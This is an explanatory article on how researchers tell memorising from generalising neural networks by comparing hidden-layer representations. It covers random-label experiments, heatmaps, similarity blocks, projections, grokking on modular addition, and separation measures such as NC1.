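# Distinguishing a memorising network from a learning network by comparing their hidden-layer representations

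## What are a memorising network and a learning network?

A neural network that classifies images is a chain of layers. Each layer takes the numbers produced by the layer before it, forms many weighted sums of them and passes the results on. The last layer gives one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights over repeated passes through a set of labelled images until the predictions match the labels. The layers between the image and the scores are called hidden layers. Since 2017, researchers have compared the numbers inside these layers to find out how a network that has learned something general about its images differs from one that has only stored their labels.

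A memorising network and a learning network can have the same design and the same training accuracy but perform very differently on new images. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained a small version of Inception, an image classifier, with 1,649,402 adjustable weights. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes such as dog and ship. They trained one copy of the network on the correct labels and another on labels drawn at random, and both reached 100% training accuracy. On 10,000 new photographs, the first copy got 85.75% right and the second got 9.78%, which is about what guessing among ten classes yields.

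A memorising network fits training labels that have no learnable relation to the inputs. A learning network has the same design but fits the true labels and also predicts well on held-out inputs, which come from the same source as the training inputs but were not used in training. Many papers use the term "generalising network" for a learning network. True labels are the correct classes, while given labels are the ones used in training, whether right or wrong.

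### The random-label experiment

Zhang and colleagues replaced every label in the training set with a class drawn at random, kept those labels fixed throughout training, and ran the usual procedure with unchanged settings. Networks of quite different designs fitted the random labels, and took longer than with true labels only by a small constant factor. The researchers had expected training to stall or slow drastically, since there was nothing left to learn. The table gives the networks' accuracies in per cent, with the usual safeguards against overfitting switched off.

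| Network and dataset | True labels, training / test | Random labels, training / test |
|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 / 85.75 | 100.0 / 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 / 76.07 | 99.82 / 9.86 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 / 52.39 | 100.0 / 10.48 |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 / 50.51 | 99.34 / 10.61 |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 99.53 / 59.80 | 95.20 / 0.11 |

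ImageNet has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, so a network that reaches 95.20% training accuracy on random labels has stored well over a million arbitrary answers. The table also shows that "predicts well" is a loose standard. A fully connected network that gets half of its test images wrong still counts as a learning network, because the same architecture trained on random labels scores at chance.

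Safeguards did not reliably prevent networks from fitting random labels. Inception V3 still fitted 91.18% of the random ImageNet labels with both dropout (switching off random units during training) and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) turned on. However, AlexNet with weight decay failed to converge on random labels.

In a variant of the experiment, Zhang and colleagues shuffled the pixels of each image separately, or replaced the image with Gaussian noise of matching mean and variance. The networks fitted these images too, and started to do so sooner than with random labels on real photographs. The researchers guessed that this was because noise images lie further apart from one another than two photographs of dogs do, which makes it easier to give them different answers. The variant is useful later because it removes a confound. A network trained on real photographs with random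 labels can still learn edges and textures, which random pixels lack.

The networks have more than enough capacity for this. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n inputs of d numbers each. For CIFAR-10, which they cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, that is 2 × 50,000 + 2,352, or about 102,000 weights. The small Inception has sixteen times as many. The proof shows only that suitable weights exist, so the experiment was needed to show that ordinary training finds them.

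*Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2021), which republished the work, presents its logic as a test for any proposed measure of generalisation. If the measure gives the same value for both twin networks, it cannot be measuring generalisation, because only one of them generalises. The same test applies to measurements of hidden layers, and some natural ones fail it.

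### Corruption degree

Zhang and colleagues also created labels between all-true and all-random by replacing each label, with probability p, by a class drawn uniformly from all K classes. This probability, called the corruption degree, is higher than the expected share of wrong labels because a random draw sometimes lands on the correct class. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, give the expected share of labels that change as p − p/K. With ten classes and a corruption degree of 80%, that is 0.80 − 0.08 = 0.72. On CIFAR-10, the procedure would redraw about 40,000 labels, and some 4,000 of them would come back correct, leaving roughly 36,000 wrong labels and 14,000 correct ones. Even at a corruption degree of 100%, about a tenth of the labels would be correct by chance.

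Excluding the correct class from the draw would make the wrong labels informative. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) explains in an appendix that if a redrawn label is never the true one, an image labelled "frog" certainly does not show a frog, so whatever helps to recognise frogs also helps slightly to predict the label. Memorising would then no longer be the only way to fit the data.

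*Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence* (Liu and Lu, 2026) departs from this convention by drawing noisy labels only from the wrong classes, so its 80% noise means 80% wrong labels. In a ten-class problem, that would be a corruption degree of about 89%. The gap is under one percentage point in the paper's own 113-class task, but percentages from papers that use different conventions need to be converted before they are compared.

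Zhang and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with varying proportions of corrupted labels. The networks fitted the training labels perfectly at every level of corruption, while test error rose steadily with corruption towards the 90% expected from random guessing. A network trained on partly corrupted labels therefore learns from the remaining signal and memorises the rest. Ketha and Ramaswamy find that the hidden layers of such a network often hold more usable information about the true classes than its predictions reflect.

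### Patterns before noise

The random-label result left open the possibility that networks memorise true labels in the same way, and only appear to learn because the answers they store happen to be right. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) investigated this in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*. They defined memorisation informally, as whatever networks do when trained on noise, and looked for differences between that and what networks do when trained on real data.

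Arpit and colleagues trained a fully connected network for one pass through the data from each of 100 random starting points, and recorded how often it got each of 1,000 examples wrong. If the network simply stored examples, it should find them all equally hard. On real data, it got many examples right nearly every time and many others wrong nearly every time, which suggests that some fit a simple pattern the network finds early. When the inputs were Gaussian noise, the error rates varied about as much as they would by chance if all examples were equally hard. With real images and random labels, the error rates varied less than on real data but more than chance would produce. Arpit and colleagues took this to mean that the network still made some use of shared patterns, so a memorising network trained on photographs may still have learned something about photographs.

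They also tracked training on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, with 20% to 80% of the labels replaced by noise. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before training accuracy got high, then fell as the network fit the noise. The learned function also grew more complicated during this period. They measured its complexity by the share of images whose predicted class could be flipped by a tiny change to the pixels. This share was higher for networks trained on noise, and it rose sharply once they began to fit the noise.

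Networks are still usually described as learning simple patterns first, and *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) starts from that description. But Liu and Lu trained networks on modular arithmetic (addition that wraps round, as on a clock face) with the whole training set in every update, and found that accuracy on the wrong labels rose first. They suggest this happens because the wrongly labelled subset is smaller, so each of its members gets a larger individual push from the shared update. They also saw a trace of the effect on MNIST, though this is weaker evidence than the arithmetic result. With 5% of labels wrong, the network matched 10.87% of the wrong labels and 2.86% of the correct ones after one pass, then 6.47% and 46.29% after the next. With ten classes, 10.87% is close to the 10% expected from guessing. Liu and Lu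 expect the effect to weaken or vanish with the small batches that most training uses.

Papers give conflicting evidence on whether memorising means storing each pair separately. Arpit and colleagues found that the number of passes needed to fit the data grew much faster with dataset size when inputs were noise than when they were real, as if unrelated items were competing for capacity. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, compared true labels, random labels and random pixels on CIFAR-10, using convolutional networks (whose units each scan the image for a small local pattern). They found the opposite trend for random labels, which took fewer passes to fit as the dataset grew. The number of passes needed to reach 95% training accuracy followed a + b/n, where n is the number of training images. With batch size and learning rate held fixed, a was 34.7 for random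 labels and 10.3 for true ones, and b lay between 72,000 and 78,000 in every condition. A random-label network would therefore need nearly 60 passes for 3,125 images but only about 36 for all 50,000. The two papers used different designs and training settings, and Attri and Guth say that they have not identified the mechanism. Neither paper found that the number of passes was independent of what else was in the dataset, as it would be for a pure lookup table.

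The method began with two 2017 papers, one by Zhang and colleagues at ICLR and the other by Arpit and colleagues at ICML. Researchers train two otherwise identical networks, one on true labels and one on noise, and attribute any differences between them to learning versus memorising. Neither paper dealt much with hidden layers, but other researchers went on to compare the hidden layers of such networks.

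### The hidden-layer representation

A hidden-layer representation is a matrix of the outputs of one layer's units, with one row per input and one column per unit. To obtain it, an experimenter freezes the trained network's weights, runs a set of inputs through the network, and records what every unit in the layer puts out. Each unit computes a weighted sum, usually with negative values set to zero, and its output for a given input is called its activation. For 10,000 images and a layer of 512 units, the matrix has about five million entries. In a convolutional layer, each unit produces a grid of values for each input, which the experimenter must either average or lay out as one long row.

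Here is a tiny one, with invented numbers, for four training images in a memorising network. The representation itself is the last three columns.

| Image | True label | Given label | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dog | ship | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| 2 | dog | frog | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 3 | ship | ship | 0.0 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| 4 | ship | dog | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.0 |

The layer looks well organised when the rows are grouped by true label. The two dogs resemble each other, and so do the two ships, mostly because of units 1 and 2. When the rows are grouped by given label, images 1 and 3, both marked "ship", have almost nothing in common except unit 3, which is active for those two and inactive for the others. Both descriptions are correct but each is incomplete, so it matters which labels a comparison used.

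Held-out inputs simplify this because they have only true labels, not given ones. But they show how the network treats inputs it did not have to fit, which can differ completely from how it treats its training inputs. Attri and Guth found that memorising networks trained on the same random labels agree with one another on the training images and disagree on new ones.

The choice of layer also matters. The class scores are weighted sums of the last hidden layer's activations, so if a network has 100% training accuracy, weighted sums of those activations must be able to separate the training images into their given classes. This is true of both the learning network and the memorising network, so finding that separation in the last hidden layer on training images fails the test that Zhang and colleagues set. The given classes need not be separable in an earlier layer or on held-out images. *Detecting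 Learning vs Memorization in Deep Neural Networks using Shared Structure* (Chaibub Neto, 2018) uses only the last hidden layer, while Ketha and Ramaswamy examine the network layer by layer.

Training starts from random weights, so even two learning networks differ from each other. Comparing one memorising network with one learning network therefore cannot show whether a difference comes from the labels or from the starting weights. Ketha and Ramaswamy train three networks per setting, and Attri and Guth train twenty. The networks' matrices cannot simply be subtracted, because units have no fixed order and column 7 in one network need not correspond to column 7 in another.

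Training settings also belong on the list. As is common in this work, Ketha and Ramaswamy generally train their networks, including the learning network, without dropout, batch normalisation (rescaling activations within each batch) or early stopping. They note that their networks often score well below the usual test accuracy as a result.

### Why look inside at all

If there are held-out inputs with trustworthy labels, held-out accuracy distinguishes a learning network from a memorising one. Measuring it takes little compute, and no plot of activations will distinguish the two better.

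Poor test accuracy does not show where in the network the failure lies. Ketha and Ramaswamy set out two possibilities for a network that has fitted corrupted labels and predicts badly. Training may have reorganised every layer around the wrong labels, so that the information needed for good predictions is gone. Or some layers may still hold that information, but later layers use it badly. In the second case, one could repair the network by reading an intermediate layer differently. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026) reports that some layers keep much of their ability to support good predictions while the network's own test accuracy falls.

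The other reason is that trustworthy labels may not exist. If the same careless process labelled both the training data and the held-out data, accuracy on the held-out data partly measures how well the network reproduces labelling mistakes. A diagnostic that needs only the activations, or only unlabelled inputs, might still work, but this is a much harder task than telling apart twin networks whose labels the experimenter chose.

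It is harder partly because networks in ordinary use do both. They train on mostly correct labels and learn a good deal, but also memorise some individual examples. Chaibub Neto designed a procedure for this situation. He makes lightly damaged copies of the training images by shuffling 5% or 10% of their pixels, and collects last-hidden-layer activations for the originals and the copies. He then fits a random forest, a standard classifier, to the originals' activations with shuffled labels, and tests it on the copies. Shuffled labels have nothing to do with what an image shows, so the forest can beat guessing only if the activations identify individual images, which he takes as a sign of memorisation. He takes it as a sign of learning if a forest fitted to the true labels does better still.

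On 2,000 pictures of pullovers and coats, all six of Chaibub Neto's networks showed learning after a few passes through the data. He reports that they could memorise without losing the ability to learn, and that dropout reduced the memorisation. One weakness of the procedure is that a layer that passed the pixels along unchanged would also identify individual images, without having memorised them. The scores also vary with how much the copies are damaged. He therefore offers the procedure as a way of ranking networks trained on the same data, not for measuring how much any one of them has memorised.

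## What do stripes and blocks in a picture of a hidden layer mean?

A quick way to inspect a hidden-layer representation is to plot it. An activation heatmap draws the activations as a grid, with one row per input, one column per unit and brighter cells for larger activations. A similarity matrix has one row and one column per input, and each cell shows how similar two inputs' activations are. A projection draws each input as a dot and places inputs with similar activations close together. People look for stripes in heatmaps, blocks in similarity matrices and clumps in projections. Whether they find any depends partly on the network and partly on how they ordered the rows or coloured the dots.

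### Six inputs and four units

Suppose the first three of six inputs belong to class A and the last three to class B. A learning network was trained on these true labels, and its memorising twin was trained on the given labels A, B, A, B, A, B. In each network, a layer of four units responds with (1, 1, 0, 0) to every input the network was trained to label A, and with (0, 0, 1, 1) to every input it was trained to label B. These invented numbers are much cleaner than any real layer's.

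| Input | True label | Memorising network's given label | Learning network, units 1–4 | Memorising network, units 1–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | 1 1 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 |
| 2 | A | B | 1 1 0 0 | 0 0 1 1 |
| 3 | A | A | 1 1 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 |
| 4 | B | B | 0 0 1 1 | 0 0 1 1 |
| 5 | B | A | 0 0 1 1 | 1 1 0 0 |
| 6 | B | B | 0 0 1 1 | 0 0 1 1 |

The learning network's heatmap has bright vertical stripes in units 1 and 2 that end at the boundary between the classes, where stripes in units 3 and 4 begin. To compute each entry of the similarity matrix, we multiply two inputs' activations unit by unit and add the products. The entry is 1 + 1 = 2 for two inputs of the same class and 0 for two of different classes, so the matrix has two bright three-by-three blocks on its diagonal and is dark elsewhere.

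In the memorising network, the same arithmetic gives a checkerboard when the inputs stand in order of true label:

| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Sorting the inputs by given label brings the blocks back:

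| Input | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

This is exactly the learning network's pattern. A picture of training inputs sorted by the labels used in training therefore cannot tell the two networks apart. Sorting by true label does tell them apart here. In the checkerboard, two different inputs of the same true class score 0.67 on average and two of different true classes score 0.89, so no block marks the true classes. (The checkerboard is regular only because the given labels alternate. Random labels would leave an irregular speckle.)

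Real layers are less clear-cut than this example. Ketha and Ramaswamy found usable information about the true classes in the hidden layers of networks that had fitted corrupted labels, so sorting by true label can still show faint blocks, especially when many of the labels were correct. The example also doesn't cover held-out inputs, since training does not force a memorising network to give them any particular activations. Sorting by true label is possible only when the true labels are known.

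The order of the columns also matters, but only for the heatmap. Swapping units 2 and 3 turns class A's response into (1, 0, 1, 0) and breaks the wide stripes into thin ones, while the similarity matrix stays the same because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Stripes are hard to see when 512 units are in arbitrary order. Grouping the columns by the class that activates each unit most can make stripes visible, but it can also create them where there is no real pattern. Even in a heatmap of random numbers, if each unit is assigned to the class with the higher average, every unit will be brighter for its assigned class. Choosing the column order on half of the inputs and drawing the other half avoids this problem.

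### Patterns from one unit or a few inputs

If the learning network gains a fifth unit that outputs 3 for every input, its heatmap gains an unbroken stripe from top to bottom, brighter than all the others, which carries no information about any input. The unit also makes the similarity matrix look more uniform, because it raises every score by 3 × 3 = 9, so pairs from the same class now score 11 and pairs from different classes 9. Centring, which means subtracting each column's average from that column, sets the fifth unit to 0 everywhere and makes the scores 1 within a class and −1 between classes. An unbroken stripe in an uncentred heatmap is therefore not evidence of either learning or memorising.

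An input with much larger activations than the rest can hide the classes, even after centring. If the fifth unit is removed again and input 3 produces (10, 10, 10, 10), input 3 scores 20 with every other input and 400 with itself, while the other inputs still score 0 or 2 with one another. On a colour scale that runs to 400, the classes are no longer visible, and the picture shows only a bright cross along input 3's row and column. After centring, the cross remains, but its arms turn negative, with scores of about −50 along them and 251 at the centre. The other five inputs score between 9 and 11.4 with one another, whichever class they belong to. Dividing each score by the sizes of the two activation vectors before plotting limits the effect of large activations on the colour scale.

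A similar effect explains a well-known pattern in heatmaps that have layers, rather than inputs, along both sides. Each cell holds a score from 0 to 1 called centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarity matrices that two layers produce for the same inputs. In very deep or very wide networks, all pairs of layers within a long consecutive run often score close to 1, which forms a large bright square. These squares appear in networks that are large relative to their training set, so one might suspect memorisation.

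Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced the squares to a small group of images. They studied ResNets (image classifiers in which shortcuts carry signals past some layers) trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of medical tissue scans. Within a square, most of the variation in activations lay along a single direction. Most images had small values along that direction, but a few had values orders of magnitude larger than the median. These few looked alike, with blue backgrounds in one network and white backgrounds in another network of the same design with different starting weights. When the researchers left out the 10% of test images with the largest values, the square disappeared in all three training runs they examined, and in one of those runs leaving out 1% was enough.

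This effect is strong in the toy layers. Without input 3, the CKA score between the learning network's layer and the memorising network's layer is 0.03. Including input 3, with activations (10, 10, 10, 10) in both layers, raises the score above 0.999, even though the two layers still group the other five inputs quite differently.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested the explanation by changing the images and the training. Images filled with the colour of a dominant image's corner pixel activated the layers in the square even more strongly than the dominant image itself. Randomly altering colours during training weakened the squares. Penalising any layer in which one direction held more than 20% of the variation removed them, with no loss of test accuracy and small gains in some settings. Networks predicted well on new images with or without a square, so a square does not show whether a network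 has memorised or learned. None of these experiments used random labels, so they do not show whether squares are more common when labels are random.

A pattern can also come from the architecture. Petrov, Voss and colleagues (2021), in *Weight Banding*, found horizontal stripes in the weights of the last convolutional layer of several standard image classifiers. Weights stay fixed whatever the input, so these stripes are not a hidden-layer representation, though pictures of the two are easy to confuse. The researchers compressed each unit's weights to three numbers per image position and drew those as colours. The stripes appeared in InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19 but not in AlexNet.

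The likely cause of the bands is global average pooling, a step after the last convolutional layer that averages over all positions in the image and so discards where things were. Petrov and colleagues suggest that the bands preserve some information about vertical position before the averaging removes it. When they trained on images rotated by 90 degrees, the bands rotated too. Removing the pooling eliminated the bands in a simplified network but not in VGG19. Pooling along the horizontal direction only moved the bands one layer back.

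The simplified network without pooling also overfitted its training set, because it needed 49 times as many weights in its final layer. The change in architecture accounts for both the overfitting and the lack of bands, so comparing this network with the one that had bands and generalised better doesn't show that bands indicate learning. Pictures of two networks can support a conclusion about learning and memorising only if the networks share a design, as the twins in the random-label experiment do.

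### Projections

A projection needs no row order. The most common method, t-SNE, finds inputs with similar activations and arranges dots on a plane so that close neighbours in the layer stay close on the page. UMAP, which *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* uses for its pictures, serves the same purpose. Neither method normally uses the labels. The person drawing the picture adds them afterwards as colours, and so must again choose between true and given labels.

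The neighbourhood hit measures how well the colours separate. It is the share of a dot's nearest neighbours on the page that belong to the same class as the dot, averaged over all dots. Rauber, Fadel and colleagues used six neighbours in *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*. In the toy memorising network, with two neighbours, the score is 100% when the dots are coloured by their given labels and 33% when they are coloured by their true labels.

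Rauber and colleagues trained fully connected networks with four hidden layers of 1,000 units, and convolutional networks, all on true labels. They projected samples of 2,000 test images from MNIST and from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and also some training images. These are some of their neighbourhood hits:

| What they projected | Images | Neighbourhood hit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, raw pixels | Test | 89.12 |
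| MNIST, fully connected, last hidden layer, untrained | Test | 83.78 |
| MNIST, fully connected, last hidden layer, trained | Test | 98.36 |
| SVHN, fully connected, last hidden layer, untrained | Test | 20.94 |
| SVHN, fully connected, first hidden layer, trained | Test | 52.78 |
| SVHN, fully connected, last hidden layer, trained | Test | 67.00 |
| SVHN, fully connected, last hidden layer, trained | Training | 71.43 |
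| SVHN, convolutional, last hidden layer, trained | Test | 85.02 |
| SVHN, convolutional, last hidden layer, trained | Training | 93.83 |

Clumps can appear in a hidden layer without any learning. The untrained MNIST network had random weights, yet its last hidden layer scored 83.78%, because handwritten digits of the same class resemble one another pixel by pixel and the random layers kept much of that resemblance. A memorising network could therefore show clumps of true classes on MNIST without having learned anything about digits. The baseline for comparison is the score of the same network before training, or of the raw pixels. On SVHN the untrained network scored only 20.94%, so training accounts for much more of the trained network's 67%.

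Rauber and colleagues suggest that a network may have overfitted if a projection separates the classes very well for training images but badly for test images. This is plausible, but their own results show that the gap in separation is hard to interpret. On SVHN, it was 4.4 percentage points for the fully connected network and 8.8 for the convolutional one, yet the convolutional network was far more accurate on test images (93.76% against 77.38%). Its gap was larger partly because it also fitted its training images better. They did not train a network on random labels, so they did not establish how large a gap would indicate memorisation.

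Projections are better for finding particular images to question. In the convolutional network's training projection, two images of a 7 that looked like 1s sat next to the cluster of 1s, although the network classified both correctly. Rauber and colleagues thought the final layer might have learned to compensate for the similarity in these two images, in which case the network would misread similar new 7s. The network misclassified only two training images in the sample, and one of them had an incorrect label.

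The SVHN pictures also showed two clusters per class, one of dark digits on light backgrounds and one of light digits on dark. When the researchers converted the images to outlines, which removes this difference, the fully connected network's test accuracy rose by 3.96 percentage points. So a class may split into several clusters because its images look different, rather than because the network stores them separately.

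Rauber and colleagues warn that t-SNE can create misleading patterns. Some of the outliers in their pictures may appear or disappear when t-SNE starts from a different random arrangement, and small changes in the data can move whole clusters. They recommend checking the quality of a projection before interpreting it. They also advise that clear separation between classes in the picture means the classes are easy to tell apart in the layer, but overlap may only mean that two dimensions were too few to show the separation.

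### Stripes in networks that do arithmetic

The clearest case of stripes that accompany learning comes from networks trained on modular addition. The inputs are two whole numbers, a and b, between 0 and p − 1, and the answer is the remainder when a + b is divided by p. There are only p² possible inputs, so one can train a network on some of them, test it on all the rest, and show every input in one picture. The usual picture shows one unit, which is one column of the hidden-layer representation, rearranged into a square with a along one side and b along the other.

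Two patterns appear in these squares. A unit whose activation follows cos(2πk(a + b)/p), where k is the whole number of waves that fit into the range, produces diagonal stripes, because cells with the same a + b have the same value and lie along diagonals. A unit that follows cos(2πka/p) + cos(2πkb/p) adds a wave in a to a separate wave in b, which produces a regular grid of bright spots. With p = 12 and k = 3, the diagonal unit is brightest wherever a + b is a multiple of 4, and the grid unit only where a and b are both multiples of 4. The diagonal unit has begun to add the two numbers, while the grid unit has only recoded each one separately.

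Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, showed how a network can get from the grid to the diagonals. His network has one hidden layer, and each hidden unit squares its weighted sum. He wrote down weights that solve the task, in which the weighted sum is cos α + cos β, with α a wave in a and β a wave in b. This gives a grid. Squaring it gives

(cos α + cos β)² = 1 + ½ cos 2α + ½ cos 2β + cos(α + β) + cos(α − β).

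The term cos(α + β) depends on a + b and produces the diagonal stripes. The other terms remain, so a single unit's picture is a mixture. The output layer combines many units with different frequencies. If the starting points of their waves satisfy a simple condition, the a + b terms reinforce one another at the correct answer, and the unwanted terms roughly cancel. With p = 97, the picture of the output for the answer 6 is a line through the cells where a + b leaves remainder 6 when divided by 97. Gromov compared pictures from before training, after training and from his formula, and saw that the trained solution was nearly the same as the formula's.

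Horizontal and vertical lines appear in the picture even before training because of the input format. The network receives each number as a list of zeros with a single 1, so a hidden unit's weighted sum is always one weight for a plus another for b. All cells in a row share a weight, as do all cells in a column, so even random weights produce a plaid pattern. Training makes the spacing of the lines regular and produces the diagonals that appear after the squaring.

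These networks also let us compare one network before and after it generalises. On modular addition, networks often reach perfect training accuracy early, stay poor on the held-out pairs for a long time, and then improve abruptly, which researchers call grokking. During the plateau, the network has fitted true labels but cannot predict new ones. It behaves like a memorising network, though it isn't strictly one because its labels follow a learnable rule. Gromov reports that the periodic structure in weights and activations is absent when the network first overfits, and appears around when test accuracy rises.

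In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues examined the process in a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They used p = 113 and trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 pairs. Training accuracy soon reached 100%, but test accuracy rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes. In the finished network, the picture of the first of the 512 units in the layer they studied was periodic, with k = 42. For 433 of the units, a formula using waves of a single frequency accounted for more than 85% of the unit's variation.

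Most of these units mix waves in a, waves in b and products of the two, so their pictures are periodic in both directions rather than clean diagonals. The diagonals emerge from weighted sums of units, so looking at units one by one would miss them. Nanda and colleagues took ten such sums that the output layer uses and found that a wave in a + b explained over 90% of the variation in each.

They then tested whether the network relies on the pattern. Replacing the 433 units' activations with the fitted waves raised the test loss, a measure of error, by 3% and left accuracy unchanged. Keeping only the parts that depend on a + b lowered the loss by 77%. Removing the ten sums from the layer made the network worse than guessing. These results are much stronger evidence than the appearance of the heatmaps, because they show that the periodic part of the activations produces the answers.

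Nanda and colleagues divided training into three phases, using two measurements on the network's outputs. One keeps only the five frequencies that the finished network uses, and the other removes them. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs without using those frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, predictions from the five frequencies improved and performance on the training pairs came to depend on them, but test performance stayed flat. Test performance rose abruptly between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, while weight decay was removing the memorised part. The structure was therefore forming for thousands of passes before test performance rose, and a network in the middle of the plateau contains both the memorised solution and the one that uses the five frequencies.

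This is an advantage over test accuracy, but the measurement depended on hindsight. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, researchers typically derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training. Nanda and colleagues note that one could test all 56 frequencies and take the largest effect instead of choosing frequencies in advance. One would still have to know that the solution consists of waves, and we have no comparable knowledge of the solution for recognising dogs and ships.

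### Do stripes detect memorised labels?

No published experiment seems to have tested whether stripes or blocks in activation pictures can detect memorised label noise in image classifiers. To test this, researchers would need to draw the pictures for many networks with known amounts of label corruption, show them to a reader without revealing the labels, and count how often the reader identified the memorising networks. The interpretation of the six-input example follows from how the example was constructed and has not been validated as a test.

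There is something close to a test for modular addition. In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) replaced 35% of the training labels with random ones and trained a network of Gromov's type with 500 hidden units. Without safeguards against overfitting, the network fitted nearly all the corrupted labels and also got nearly all the held-out pairs right. They asked whether different units were responsible for these two results.

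They did not look at pictures. They measured how periodic each unit's weights were, using the inverse participation ratio (IPR), which Gromov had borrowed from physics. A Fourier transform splits a list of weights into waves, and if f₁, f₂ and so on are the strengths of those waves, then

IPR = (f₁⁴ + f₂⁴ + …) / (f₁² + f₂² + …)².

The IPR is 1 if all the strength is in one wave, 0.5 if two waves share it equally, and 1/97, or about 0.01, if it is spread evenly over 97 waves. A high value corresponds to regular stripes. The measure also works for inputs with too many dimensions to show in a flat picture. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) applies it to sums of four numbers, whose inputs would need a four-dimensional grid, and finds that units become periodic there as well.

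In Doshi and colleagues' network, the units fell into two groups, one with high IPR and one with low. When the researchers deleted units one at a time, starting with the least periodic, accuracy on the corrupted labels fell steadily while accuracy on held-out pairs stayed high. Overall training accuracy levelled off near 65%, the share of labels they had not corrupted. When they started with the most periodic units, held-out accuracy fell and the network continued to reproduce the corrupted labels. In this network, low periodicity identified the units that stored wrong answers.

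The result has limits even for arithmetic. Batch normalisation can lead the network to ignore corrupted labels. Doshi and colleagues found that such networks still contained low-IPR (non-periodic) units, but that batch normalisation had reduced their effect. Someone who only counted these units would wrongly conclude that the network was memorising. Interpreting the weights therefore also requires checking how strongly the network uses each unit.

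Liu and Lu found the opposite problem in networks whose units set negative sums to zero instead of squaring every sum. They trained a network with wrong labels on 80% of the training pairs, and it did poorly on new pairs. They then kept only the strongest wave in each unit's weights. The reduced network had near-perfect test accuracy, so the strongest waves held the rule. A network built from the discarded parts still fitted the wrong labels, so the same units had also memorised those labels.

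Liu and Lu also tried sorting whole units into a learning group and a memorising group, as Doshi and colleagues had done with periodicity. This improved test accuracy, but much less than splitting each unit's weights by frequency. The two papers differ in the type of unit, the amount of noise and other training settings, so it is unclear which difference determines whether memorised labels get their own units. In Liu and Lu's networks, a unit with clear, regular stripes can also store wrong labels in irregularities that the stripes make hard to see.

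## Do the classes separate differently from layer to layer?

Class separation measures the block structure of a similarity matrix as a number, so we can track it across layers and compare two networks without judging colours by eye. The number still depends on which inputs and labels we use to calculate it.

### The separation ratio and linear probes

In a layer with a single unit, the within-class variance is the average squared distance between an input's activation and the average for its class. The between-class variance is the average squared distance between the class averages and the overall average. The separation ratio is the within-class variance divided by the between-class variance, so a small ratio means the classes are tight relative to the distance between them.

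Here are invented activations for a learning network and its memorising twin, with two inputs in each class:

| Network | Inputs | Grouped by | Class A | Class B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Training | True label | 0.9, 1.1 | −0.9, −1.1 | 0.01 |
| Memorising | Training | Given label | 0.9, 1.1 | −0.9, −1.1 | 0.01 |
| Memorising | Training | True label | 0.9, −1.1 | 1.1, −0.9 | 100 |
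| Learning | Held-out | True label | 0.7, 1.1 | −0.7, −1.1 | 0.05 |
| Memorising | Held-out | True label | 1, −0.8 | −1, 0.8 | 81 |

In the last row, class A averages 0.1 and class B averages −0.1. Every input lies 0.9 from its class average, so the within-class variance is 0.81. The class averages lie 0.1 from the overall average of 0, so the between-class variance is 0.01. The ratio of within-class to between-class variance is therefore 0.81 / 0.01 = 81. The twins have the same ratio on training inputs grouped by given label, but very different ratios on held-out inputs.

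For a layer with many units, the two variances become matrices, Σ_W within classes and Σ_B between them. With K classes, the usual measure is

NC1 = (1/K) · trace(Σ_W Σ_B†).

The dagger stands for a pseudo-inverse, which inverts Σ_B only along the directions in which the class averages differ. The formula divides the within-class variance along each of these directions by the between-class variance, then adds up the results. Within-class spread in any other direction doesn't count. With one unit and two classes, NC1 is half the ratio in the table because of the factor 1/K.

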